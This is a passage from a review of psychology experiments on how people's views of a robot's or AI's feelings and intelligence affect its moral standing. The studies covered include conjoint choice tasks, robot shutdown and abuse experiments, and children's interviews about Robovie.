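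We can't use the consciousness ratings to decide between these, because people seem to use "conscious" for both thinking and feeling, as the 2007 loadings suggest. A participant who rates the Geks as more conscious may mean that they suffer more, or just that they are more alert.

### Testing whether perceived consciousness is the cause

Participants rated consciousness after they had decided whom to save, so they may have adjusted their ratings to justify the decision. The ratings for human-like biology are consistent with this. In all three experiments, people who saved the more human-like aliens also rated them as more conscious, while those who saved the other group did not rate the two groups significantly differently. Perceived consciousness may have led people to save the human-like aliens, but those who saved the other group also had a motive to rate the two as equally conscious.

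Mazor and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which they tried to hold people's beliefs about consciousness constant. In the scenario, a fire traps 10 aliens with red blood, 10 with yellow blood and 11 with green blood, and the scientists can save only one group. The three species are otherwise identical and harmless to humans. Half of the 502 participants read that all three species have exactly the same level of consciousness and experience the world in the same way. The other half read that the species' blood is the same temperature. If people favour red blood only because they take it as a sign of consciousness, the preference should disappear among participants who read that the species are equally conscious.

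Most participants in both groups saved the eleven green-blooded aliens. Of those who read about equal consciousness, 29 saved the red-blooded aliens and 4 the yellow-blooded ones, compared with 23 and 1 among those who read about temperature. So a feature can affect whom people save even after they have read that it makes no difference to consciousness, although some participants may not have believed this. The researchers tried this only with blood colour. To run a similar experiment with the Geks and the Rubs, researchers would have to tell participants that both species feel exactly the same things, then check whether participants still save the species that can tell two reds apart.

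## Experiments with written descriptions of robots and AI

Several teams have written descriptions of robots or AI systems and asked people how wrong it would be to harm them, whether to sacrifice them or which rights to give them. Readers have less reason to assume that a clever machine can suffer than that a clever alien can, because they know plenty of machines that calculate well and presumably feel nothing. If describing a robot as intelligent still raises its moral standing, that therefore supports the two-source hypothesis more strongly than the same result with aliens would. The teams' findings mostly agree on the effect of feeling but differ on the effect of intelligence.

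### Sacrificing a robot to save people

In a 2019 study led by Sari Nijssen of Radboud University and Markus Paulus of LMU Munich, participants could sacrifice one individual to save other people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was clearly a machine, and the researchers humanised the humanlike robot to varying degrees, according to Boing Boing. Participants were less likely to sacrifice a robot when the researchers presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions, according to Radboud's press release, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019). LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* reports that some people were willing to endanger human lives out of concern for robots.

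A general reluctance to sacrifice anyone can't explain this, because it would have protected the plain machine too. But when a robot has thoughts, pain and emotions, any of the three could have protected it. Paulus gives the most weight to feelings. The Outline goes further, reporting that the AI's hunger made people spare it while its rational capacities made no difference, and concluding that intelligence has very little to do with why people care about AI. *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an early version of the conjoint paper by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, more cautiously says that emotional experiences had the clearest effect but other experiences also protected the robot.

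Ladak and his co-authors also cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues that tested feeling and thinking separately. Describing robots as able to feel raised their moral standing, but describing them as able to think and reflect had no effect. This fits the view that only experience counts, and it is the opposite of what Sytsma and Machery found for their alien race. However, Lee and colleagues could have missed a small effect, which the conjoint experiment was much more likely to detect.

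### Two introductions to the same robot

Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, kept a robot's behaviour much the same but varied the explanation for it. In one introduction, the robot has "his very own personality", remembers people, gets upset when someone mistreats it, and was excited and a little nervous about its first experiment. In the other, it stores and retrieves names, mimics an upset response, and was neither excited nor nervous. Each of 193 participants received one introduction, then read about someone mistreating the robot, for instance by insulting it or switching it off after it had asked to stay in sleep mode.

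Participants rated how strongly they objected on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.27 for the robot with a mind and 2.96 for the robot without one, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Describing the robot as having a mind made people object slightly more, but their objections were still mild on average, below the midpoint of the scale. Like Nijssen's humanised robot, this one was given both thoughts and feelings, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

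The robot's reaction to mistreatment may also have mattered. Objections averaged 2.86 when it did nothing and 3.29 when it protested emotionally, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They averaged about 3.2 when it protested without emotion, so participants may have been responding to the protest itself rather than to any sign of distress.

Another 67 people read one of the introductions and then spent ten minutes with Vector, a small companion robot. Those who had read that Vector thinks and feels again objected more to mistreating it (3.98 out of 5, against 3.57), but they were no less willing to humiliate it. Keijsers and her colleagues measured this willingness by asking participants to choose one of four reviews, two of them condescending, to display next to Vector at an open day. The people who objected most to mistreatment were more likely to choose a condescending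 review. But those reviews were also affectionate (one described Vector as "an adorable robot companion"), so people may have chosen them out of fondness.

### How a choice task isolates one feature

In the conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues, 1,163 people in the United States read about pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 choices.

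The researchers studied 11 features but showed each participant only seven, to keep the task manageable. Most features had three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". One pair might consist of a highly intelligent being with a human-like body that never expresses emotions, and a somewhat intelligent being with no body that expresses them a great deal. A participant might choose the first because of its intelligence or because of its body. To separate these effects, the researchers assigned the levels at random, so across all 30,238 descriptions, human-like bodies and emotional expression were about equally common among highly intelligent and somewhat intelligent beings. If participants chose the highly intelligent beings more often, the stated level of intelligence must have caused the difference.

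Participants always chose one of two beings, so the average being had a 50% chance of being chosen. The published estimates imply that participants chose beings that don't express emotions about 39% of the time, those that express them somewhat 49% of the time, and those that express them to a great extent 61% of the time. Expressing emotions to a great extent, rather than not at all, therefore raised a being's chance of being chosen by 22 percentage points.

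### Intelligence beside the other features

The table gives the effects in percentage points. The first two columns of figures compare a being that has a feature with one that lacks it entirely. Intelligence is an exception. It had only two levels, because a being with no intelligence could hardly use language or recognise emotions. The last column gives the gain from the middle level to the top one, which allows a fairer comparison with intelligence.

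| Feature | Middle level | Top level | Gain from middle to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 11.3 | 23.7 | 12.4 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
| Body (robot-like, then human-like) | 6.6 | 15.9 | 9.3 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| Uses human language | 7.0 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
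| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| Intelligence | Baseline | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The remaining feature was the being's purpose. Participants were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being that works for a business, entertains people or is a subject of scientific experiments than one that provides companionship.

Every feature made participants more likely to think it wrong to harm the being, and none of the 95% intervals includes zero. One step up in intelligence raised the likelihood by 8.4 points (95% interval 6.5 to 10.2), while two steps up in expressing emotions raised it by 22 points. A single step up in intelligence had about two-thirds the effect of a single step up in expressing emotions, and about the same effect as a step up in cooperation. The effect of intelligence was still modest in absolute terms. Participants chose the highly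 intelligent beings about 54% of the time, or about 56% excluding the third of tasks in which both beings were equally intelligent.

A more capable AI would probably improve in several of these ways at once. Going from the middle to the top level on intelligence, language, autonomy and complexity adds 20.7 points in total, compared with 12 points for a step up in expressing emotions. This total assumes that the effects add, which fits the early version of the paper, where Ladak and colleagues report no systematic interactions between features. Becoming much more capable in general could therefore lead people to give an AI more protection than becoming somewhat more expressive would.

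A forced choice does not measure how wrong people think the harm is. Someone who thinks that no machine can be wronged still has to pick one of the two beings. Ladak and colleagues compared these sceptics with everyone else and found a difference only for intelligence, whose effect was about 7 points smaller among the sceptics. The difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of comparisons. If the difference is real, intelligence matters more to people who think that a machine could have moral standing, and the average of 8.4 points understates its effect on them.

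### Whether participants inferred feeling from intelligence

Ladak and colleagues described only behaviour and never stated that a being feels anything, because some people think an AI can't have feelings. Participants could still have inferred feeling from intelligence, especially as the instructions gave virtual copies of human brains as an example of an artificial being. About 40% of the participants who read about intelligence were told nothing about whether the being expressed emotions, and had to guess. If intelligence matters only as a sign of emotion, it should have had a larger effect on this group than on participants who were told about emotional expression.

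Trying to avoid damage had a weaker effect than cooperation or a human-like body, which is a problem for the view that only feeling matters. A being that shrinks from damage seems to feel pain, and the 2007 survey linked reluctance to harm more closely to pain than to almost anything else. But participants may have had a simpler kind of avoidance in mind, like that of a cleaning robot whose sensors keep it from falling down the stairs.

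The results are worse for typecasting, because acting on moral judgments protected a being more than any other feature did. A defender of typecasting could reply that a being with a conscience is also less dangerous, and that this reassures people enough to outweigh any standing lost through typecasting. But typecasting would then be too weak to lower the standing of an AI that people regard as morally responsible.

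### Humanlike or well-meaning

Ladak and his co-authors have interpreted their results in two ways. In the early version of their paper, they argue that people protect whatever seems human. They draw on a distinction between traits that separate people from objects, such as emotion and warmth, and traits that separate people from animals, such as language and higher thought. Both kinds raised moral standing, but the first raised it more. If they are right, a human-like body should itself raise moral standing, even when participants also read about a being's emotions and intelligence, and it did. When the researchers asked another 20 people to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen beings that seemed more human.

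*I saw it on YouTube* (Kuster et al.) also suggests that a robot's body and its apparent mind affect people differently. Kuster et al. showed 160 participants videos of a robot vacuum cleaner and of machines by the robotics company Boston Dynamics. Abilities that were unexpectedly human-like seemed to be stronger cues to mind than appearance, while appearance may have attracted more compassion. If so, a human-like body can protect a machine without making it seem to have more of a mind.

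In the published paper, Ladak and colleagues emphasise prosociality, the tendency to treat others well, and count four of the five features with the strongest effects as prosocial: moral judgment, cooperation, recognising emotions and expressing emotions. They suggest that people see AI as a threat to their jobs, identity and even survival, and so give it moral standing only if it shows good intentions. Piazza and colleagues similarly found that harmful animals lose standing however much they can feel.

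The experiment offers little support for the idea that an AI's other traits matter only if it has good intentions. If that were so, intelligence should count for more in a cooperative AI than in an uncooperative one, where intelligence would be alarming. The early version reports no such pattern. Recognising emotions is also not clearly prosocial, since swindlers need to do it too. Good intentions probably do raise an AI's standing, given the effects of moral judgment and cooperation.

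### Skill at making art

Creating paintings is a more striking sign of intelligence than the word "intelligence" on a list. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) used images generated by a program trained on about 81,000 paintings, selecting ten that people couldn't reliably tell from human work. In the first study, 140 participants rated the program's mind either before or after viewing and pricing the images.

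On a scale from 0 to 4, participants gave the program 2.59 for its ability to create art, 1.85 for agency and only 0.34 for experience. Seeing the images had no significant effect on ratings of agency or experience. It slightly raised ratings of the program's ability to create and experience art, but not once the researchers controlled for how highly each participant valued the images. The order of the tasks had a clearer effect on how much participants valued the images. Those who rated the program's mind first valued them at $2,149 on average, and those who saw the images first at $3,244, so thinking about whether a machine has a mind seems to have made its work less impressive to participants.

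A second study, with 263 participants, measured moral standing with six items, such as whether the program "deserves protection" and "has legitimate interests". Some participants also saw other people's valuations of the images, which the researchers had tripled for one group and divided by three for another. Moral standing averaged 1.17 out of 4 and didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw the tripled valuations rated the program lower on agency than those who hadn't yet seen the images (1.31 against 1.86), so high valuations evidently didn't make people think the program had a more capable mind.

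These results are weak evidence that skill doesn't matter. All participants knew from the start that the program makes images, so the researchers compared people who had seen its skill with people who had only read about it. No group rated a program that paints badly. The second study had about 66 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It would probably have detected an effect as large as that of intelligence on the trablans, but could easily have missed one as small as Keijsers and colleagues found.

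### Beliefs about robots and the rights people would give them

In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) asked 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia what future robots will be able to do, instead of telling them what robots can do. They took the capacities from Malle's questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants were confident that robots will be able to perceive and interact with the world (5.77), unsure whether robots will have the cognition involved in deliberating and making moral choices (4.02), and doubtful that robots will have feelings (2.67).

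Participants also rated 20 possible rights, which fell into two groups. They mildly opposed social and political rights, such as voting and owning property (3.47 on average), but favoured a group that included access to energy, software updates and freedom from abuse (5.02). Support for the second group is weaker evidence of moral standing than it may seem, since someone can agree that a robot should have energy and updates simply because it won't work without them.

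The researchers then asked participants how convincing they would find 21 reasons for granting robots rights if robots had the relevant capacities. One group of reasons, which included learning, using language, having memories and being super-intelligent, averaged 3.73. Another, which included feelings, pain, love, having a conscience and acting on moral considerations, averaged 4.62. Participants thus found feeling a more convincing reason than intelligence, as in the studies by Nijssen and Lee. But they treated conscience and feeling as reasons of the same kind, and these also correspond to the two strongest features in the conjoint experiment. Psychologists who put morality on the agency scale and pain on the experience scale separate two things that people seem to group together when they think about what would make a machine matter morally.

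De Graaf and her colleagues divided the participants into three groups according to their opinions of robot rights, and found that the beliefs about robots' capacities that predicted support for rights varied between the groups. Both among the 99 people most favourable to robot rights and among the 93 most sceptical, those who expected robots to have more cognition were more willing to grant them social and political rights. Among the 245 in between, belief in robots' feelings was the only belief about capacities that predicted support for these rights, and it accounted for 19% of the variation.

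These are only correlations, and the grouping makes them harder to interpret. The researchers sorted people partly by their support for rights, then tried to explain the remaining differences in support within each group. This can hide or distort a relationship that holds across the whole sample.

### Unease at machines with minds

People might give less protection to a machine that seems to feel if they find it disturbing. Gray and Wegner (2012) found that perceived feeling causes the *uncanny valley*, the creepiness that some people report when they deal with humanlike machines. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Złotowski and others (2017) in which people also reported more negative attitudes towards autonomous robots, partly because such robots seemed to threaten human jobs and uniqueness.

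Feeling and autonomy also made people less willing to harm a machine, so unease and moral standing can evidently increase together. A person might be horrified by the idea of a computer in pain and therefore want nobody to hurt it. Unease should lower moral standing only if it turns into hostility, or if people deny that the machine has feelings so that they can stop worrying about it.

The early version of the conjoint paper looked for a point beyond which more of a feature counts against a being. Increasing a machine's emotions from "somewhat" to "to a great extent" added 12.0 points to its protection, slightly more than the 10.1 points for the previous step, so there was no sign that strong emotions repelled people. But participants were reading a line in a table, and Ladak and his co-authors acknowledge that such an abstract description may not provoke the unease that a lifelike robot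 would.

*Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024) reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which robots described as detecting people's thoughts seemed eerier than robots described as detecting their emotions. Recognising emotions was among the stronger protective features in the conjoint experiment, but reading thoughts might not be as protective, because a machine intelligent enough to guess what someone is thinking could seem more like an intruder than a victim.

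### Telling people that a machine feels

Written descriptions let researchers separate traits that always occur together in a real machine. Keijsers and her colleagues could describe one robot that gets upset and another that only mimics being upset. The two would look identical to an observer, so nobody could make this comparison with physical robots alone. Written descriptions are therefore well suited to testing whether people think feeling or intelligence ought to count morally.

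Experiments with written descriptions depend on participants believing what they read, and many seem to believe only part of it. Before the study with Vector, Keijsers and colleagues asked 51 people to read one of the two introductions and rate the robot on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey, from 1 (very incapable) to 5 (very capable). The introduction that described the robot as thinking and feeling led to an average rating of 2.64, higher than the 1.90 for the other version but still below the midpoint. Someone who reads that a robot is proud and nervous, but doubts it, might protect the robot more if convinced. The modest effects of describing a robot as having feelings may therefore underestimate how much people would care about a machine they believed could suffer.

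Written descriptions could also exaggerate how much a robot's described traits affect people's judgements, because people who encounter a robot have much else to judge it by. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that framing and behaviour affected people's perception of a robot's mind in virtual settings but not in real ones. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, writes that in her own research, changing a robot's behaviour has not reliably produced the intended reaction, probably because people start with such different ideas of what robots are. Those ideas also influence how people respond to a sentence about a robot's feelings. Outside experiments, people usually aren't told whether a robot feels anything and have to judge from its behaviour.

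## Laboratory encounters with physical robots

In some experiments, people meet an actual robot and then have to switch it off, hit it with a hammer or watch someone shut it in a closet. Researchers can record what people do as well as what they say, and participants don't have to rely on a written description of the robot. But the behaviour is hard to interpret, because someone who hesitates to switch off a robot may think it would be wrong, or may be surprised, too polite to interrupt it, or unsure what the experimenter wants.

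### Switching off the iCat

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) tested whether people are more reluctant to switch off an intelligent robot. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind together with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot whose face can look happy, surprised, angry or sad. In Mastermind, players work out a hidden combination of colours. The iCat suggested good moves to some participants and poor moves to others. It was also either agreeable, asking kindly if it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

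Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, the iCat immediately began to plead to stay on. Participants switched it off by turning a dial, which slowed its speech until it fell silent. The researchers measured hesitation as the time between the instruction and the dial reaching the "off" position.

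Forty-nine people took part, most of them connected with Eindhoven University of Technology. The researchers excluded seven because a software error had given them the same puzzle several times, and four because of other irregularities. The remaining 38 all switched the robot off. The table gives their average hesitation in seconds, with the number of people in brackets.

| The iCat's advice | Disagreeable | Agreeable |
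|---|---|---|
| Good | 15.3 (8) | 34.5 (8) |
| Poor | 11.8 (11) | 17.7 (11) |

Both intelligence (*p* = 0.048) and agreeableness (*p* = 0.015) had a statistically significant effect on hesitation.

### What "three times as long" compares

Bartneck and colleagues report that participants hesitated almost three times as long to switch off the intelligent, agreeable robot as the unintelligent, disagreeable one (34.5 to 11.8). The robots differed in both traits, so this ratio does not isolate the effect of intelligence. However, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, at one point attribute the threefold hesitation to "agreeable or intelligent suggestions", as if either trait alone would be enough.

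Good advice added about 17 seconds when the robot was agreeable, but only about 3 when it was disagreeable. The experiment is too small to establish that people care about a robot's intelligence only if the robot is pleasant. The difference between the two effects was not significant (*p* is about 0.18, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations).

Even the overall effect of intelligence is uncertain. Hesitation varied much more among the eight people with the intelligent, agreeable robot (a standard deviation of 23 seconds) than among those with a disagreeable robot (6 to 9 seconds), so one or two very slow people could have raised that group's average considerably. The usual test assumes that all groups vary equally, and a test without that assumption, again calculated from the published figures, gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 for intelligence and 0.03 for agreeableness.

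### What hesitation might mean

Bartneck and colleagues used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed. They reasoned that people should have no trouble switching off a mere machine with its owner's permission, so anyone who hesitates must see it as alive to some degree. They report no separate measure of how alive it seemed, so this remains an assumption. Seeing the robot as alive also wouldn't be enough to give it moral standing, since most gardeners know that weeds are alive and see nothing wrong with pulling them up.

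The researchers also suggest that participants were returning a favour, as people do even with computers that have helped them. Good advice in a cooperative game is a form of help, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the robot's intelligence from the effect of its helpfulness. A robot that played well against the participants would have been just as intelligent without helping them. Enjoyment can't explain the longer hesitation, because participants who received good advice enjoyed playing less than those who received poor advice, perhaps because the game was easier.

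Some of the hesitation may have been politeness, since participants who had just spent eight minutes with a courteous robot may have let it finish speaking. The clock was already running when the iCat began to plead, and turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so participants spent nearly all of the measured time listening or deciding. The robot pleaded in every version, so we can't tell how long people would have taken to switch off a silent one.

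### Electric shocks and hammers

People who switch off a pleading robot may still think it has some moral standing. An experiment described in *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) shows why. It copied Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which participants believed they were giving a man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory task, but replaced the man with a robot. The robot shook its arms, begged participants to stop and complained that the shocks were hurting it, while the experimenter urged anyone who wanted to stop to continue.

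All 20 participants in Bartneck and Hu's experiment gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that they copied, 40% of participants gave a man the maximum, and the average final shock was 315 volts. People are therefore probably more willing to hurt a robot than a man, although the two experiments took place decades apart. But the 40% who gave the man the maximum shock presumably believed that he could be wronged, and obeyed anyway. The participants who shocked the robot may also have obeyed despite moral concern for it, and Bartneck and Hu say that their participants showed compassion for it.

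In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), the researchers asked 25 students to destroy a robot with a hammer. Each student first spent three minutes using a torch to guide a cheap robot called the Crawling Microbug, in either a "smart" or a "stupid" version. The smart version followed the light. The stupid version drove more or less at random because the researchers had turned one of its two light sensors down to the minimum. The researchers then told every student that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence and that they must kill it at once to stop it passing on its genes.

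Students hit the stupid robot 9.6 times on average and the smart one 3.4 times (*p* = 0.045). The experimenter told them to keep hitting until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so the number of hits was the number needed to kill it, and a lower number does not necessarily show restraint. A student could keep the number low by striking hard, and Bartneck and colleagues suggest that some may have done this as a mercy killing. A robot that drives around at random may also be harder to hit. The two robots did not differ significantly in how badly the students damaged them.

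The researchers then used the numbers of hits and broken pieces to predict which robot each student had destroyed, and were right for 19 of the 25 (76%). They compare this with a chance level of 50%, but guessing "smart" every time would have been right for 14 students (56%). They also fitted the prediction to the same 25 people they tested it on.

Higher perceived intelligence also did not consistently go with fewer hits. Women rated the robots as more intelligent than men did, but hit them 8.1 times on average, while men hit them 4.8 times. The difference in hits was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to the women having less practice with a hammer. They also acknowledge that a smarter robot may have seemed more expensive.

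The students' discomfort is better evidence of concern than the number of hits. One called the task inhumane, another said the robot was innocent, and almost all of them giggled or laughed, as some of Milgram's participants had. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that people felt guilt and shame about destroying the smart robot. But Bartneck and colleagues don't report which robot the comments were about, so they can't be used to show that intelligence made a difference. The researchers also lost what would have been the most useful measure, how long students hesitated before the first blow, because their camera failed to record sound.

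### A robot that objects

Horstmann and colleagues had 85 participants, nearly all of them students, each spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and was polite but businesslike with the others. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch Nao off if they liked. With about half of each group, Nao said it was scared and asked them not to.

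Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 42, so the objection clearly had an effect. Whether Nao had been personal or businesslike made no significant difference to the decision.

These refusals are among the better behavioural evidence of moral concern. Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Other reasons, such as curiosity about what it would do next or fear of doing something wrong, had nothing to do with Nao's welfare. Obedience probably reduced the number of refusals. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated the offer to switch Nao off at 2.9 on average, which means many felt the experimenter wanted them to do it.

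Obedience may also explain why nobody refused to switch off the iCat. The experimenter told participants to do it, whereas Nao's participants were told they could choose. Participants who thought the robot mattered had more reason to refuse with the iCat than with Nao, because switching off the iCat would erase its memory for ever. The experiments also used different robots and conversations, so this explanation is tentative.

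The hesitation times suggest something else. The table shows the average number of seconds before people who switched Nao off first tried to do so, excluding the time the robot spent objecting.

| Earlier conversation | Nao objected | Nao didn't object |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Businesslike | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Participants waited longest to switch Nao off when it had been businesslike and then suddenly said that it was scared. Horstmann and colleagues think that this outburst surprised people, who had to reconcile it with their impression of a machine. If hesitation measured moral concern, one would expect people to wait longer after a personal conversation, which made them like Nao more. Liking Nao more seems to have made participants more stressed afterwards, but not slower to switch it off.

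When the businesslike robot objected to being switched off, people hesitated more than three times as long, a larger ratio than in the iCat comparison. So a long delay can easily come from surprise. The hesitation times also leave out everyone who left Nao on, including the people who felt sorriest for it. If compassion makes some people refuse and surprise makes others wait, studies should report refusals and delays separately.

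People's existing attitudes toward robots also matter. Among those with strongly negative attitudes, neither the robot's objection nor the style of conversation affected hesitation. Oberlender and Erel cite a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with more positive attitudes were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on.

The experiment shows that some people will act on a robot's stated fear when they have a choice, even after a conversation in which the robot showed no feelings. It doesn't test the effect of intelligence, since Nao performed the same tasks in every version.

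### Robovie in the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) combined an encounter with a long interview. Ninety children, aged 9, 12 or 15, each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that shook hands, talked about coral and asked for a hug. The researchers secretly controlled the robot, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone was controlling it. During a guessing game, an experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that the experimenter's remarks hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark, but she put it in the closet anyway.

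Hardly any of the children spoke up, but in the interview 54% said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. 98% said the same about a person, and none did about a broom. The children's behaviour alone would therefore have understated their objections. They may have kept quiet because an adult was in charge. Most also hadn't corrected Robovie earlier, when it got the colour of their shoes wrong, and many said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward.

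The interview could distinguish moral judgment from politeness better than a measure of hesitation can. Kahn and colleagues counted a child as reasoning morally only if the child said that shutting Robovie away was wrong, said it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and gave fairness or harm as the reason. A child who thought it merely rude might well have accepted it in a country with different manners. By this standard, 31% of the children reasoned morally about Robovie and 74% about a person.

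However, the children had just heard Robovie say that it was scared and that the experimenter was being unfair, so they may have been repeating its reasons rather than giving their own. To check this, the researchers would have needed another group of children who saw Robovie go without objecting.

The answers also differed by age in a way that bears on intelligence. There were 30 children in each age group.

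| Age | Robovie is intelligent | Robovie has feelings | Not all right to put it in the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 67% | 57% |
| 12 | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| 15 | 70% | 43% | 37% |

Objections followed perceived feeling more closely than perceived intelligence. The 12-year-olds were less likely than the 9-year-olds to call Robovie intelligent but more likely to object. The 15-year-olds thought it about as intelligent as the 12-year-olds did, but fewer of them believed that it had feelings, and fewer objected. This fits the view that only feeling counts. However, three small groups are weak evidence, and older children differ from younger ones in many other ways.

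Individual children didn't always connect a robot's mind with its moral standing. When the researchers grouped the children by their answers, one group of 28 tended to rate Robovie high on mental states and social qualities but only moderately on moral standing. Another eight tended to give it high moral standing even though they saw less of a mind in it. The mental-state score combined intelligence with feelings, so we can't tell from the grouping which of the two these children attributed to Robovie.

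To avoid counting concern for an expensive machine as concern for Robovie, Kahn and colleagues asked children to imagine that aliens had come to an Earth inhabited only by robots. In this scenario, 79% said it would be wrong for the aliens to crush Robovie and recycle the material. The scenario didn't remove every other consideration. Only 11% said that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell it, perhaps because the aliens had taken it.

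### Insults and bystanders

People sometimes abuse robots without anyone telling them to, which makes obedience a less likely explanation. Keijsers and Bartneck (2018), in *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, studied verbal abuse of a virtual robot, which allows people to be very abusive without breaking anything. Participants who saw less of a mind in the robot tended to abuse it more, which resembles dehumanization among people. But while making people feel powerful usually encourages them to dehumanize others, here it reduced the abuse and did not affect how much mind they saw in the robot.

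The link between perceived mind and abuse is only a correlation, and someone who has just insulted a robot has a motive to deny that the insult bothered it. In an experiment by Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel with the robot Vector, reading that the robot thinks and feels did not make people less willing to humiliate it. A robot with a mind might even be a more tempting target, since there is little point in humiliating something that can't notice.

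People can also judge abuse harshly without being reluctant to take part in it. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) found no significant difference in how viewers morally judged the same abuse of a robot and of a human. Yet everyone in the earlier shock experiment gave the robot the maximum voltage. Those participants would have had to disobey an experimenter to refuse, while the viewers faced no such pressure.

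Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, studied how people react when they witness the abuse of a robot. Participants reported more personal distress when the robot briefly shut down afterwards than when it reacted emotionally or didn't react at all. This suggests that their distress didn't depend only on how upset the robot seemed. A robot that suddenly stops may seem injured or just broken, and in the second case a bystander could worry about being blamed.

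### How a robot arm shuts down

Oberlender and Erel tested whether the way a robot moves as it shuts down affects how people see it. They asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm leaned in and moved as if it were following their work. Afterwards, a researcher asked each student to switch the arm off so that it wouldn't overheat. For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, the arm slowly folded itself up before the motors stopped.

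Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described it negatively, for example by saying that it looked as if it was dying. One called the collapse "tragic". Of the 20 who saw it fold up, 17 described it neutrally, often as going to sleep. All the students had pressed the same button for the same reason, so the contrast came from the movement they saw afterwards. Oberlender and Erel didn't ask whether switching the arm off was wrong, and students could feel sad at the sight without believing they had wronged it.

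Students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more intelligent than those who saw it collapse (3.61 against 3.05 on a scale from 1 to 5), although it had behaved identically for both groups while they worked. They also rated it as more alive (3.09 against 2.68) and slightly more likeable. People's impressions of intelligence, life and pleasantness evidently influence one another or respond to the same cues. Making a robot cleverer may therefore change how alive or likeable it seems, and either change could make people hesitate.

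The students seem to have been more upset by the shutdown of the arm they rated as less alive. This appears to contradict the iCat experiment's assumption that switching off a robot matters more to people the more alive it seems. But the students rated the arm only after it had stopped, and those who had just seen it "die" had an obvious reason to rate it as less alive. To test the assumption, researchers would need to ask people how alive the robot seems before switching it off.

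## Experiments on whether harm and help change the mind people perceive

Students judged a robot arm to be more or less alive depending on how it shut down, so what happens to a being can evidently change how people see it. This matters for the claim that people give moral standing to whatever they think can feel, because that claim requires people to perceive feeling first and grant standing as a result.

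### Three explanations for one correlation

Suppose that people who think crabs feel pain also tend to object to boiling them alive. Any of these causes could be responsible:

- perceived pain → objection to boiling
- objection to boiling → perceived pain
- perceived pain ← fondness for crabs → objection to boiling

All three produce the same correlation, and more than one may operate at once.

A mediation analysis can't settle the order either if the researchers only measured perceived experience. Suppose again that a description raises a robot's perceived experience by 10 points and its moral standing by 6, and that 4 of those 6 points seem to pass through perceived experience. The researchers could also run the analysis with moral standing as the middle step. If each extra point of standing goes with 0.5 points of experience, then 3 of the 10 points of experience (6 × 0.5) seem to pass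 through moral standing. Both calculations use the same answers, and the arithmetic doesn't favour either order.

Researchers can separate the two directions of causation by randomising the supposed cause. To test whether perceived feeling raises moral standing, they vary what participants learn about a being's feelings. To test the reverse, they describe the same being to everyone, vary how someone treats it, and measure how much mind participants see in it.

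### Stabbing a robot called George

The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* summarises five studies from 2013 in which Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner tested whether harming a being changes how much mind people see in it. Some participants read about a nurse who deliberately unplugged the food supply of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, while others read that she did her job properly. The first group attributed more mind to the patient. People also attributed more mind to a corpse when it was harmed, and to a social robot called George when a scientist stabbed it with a scalpel.

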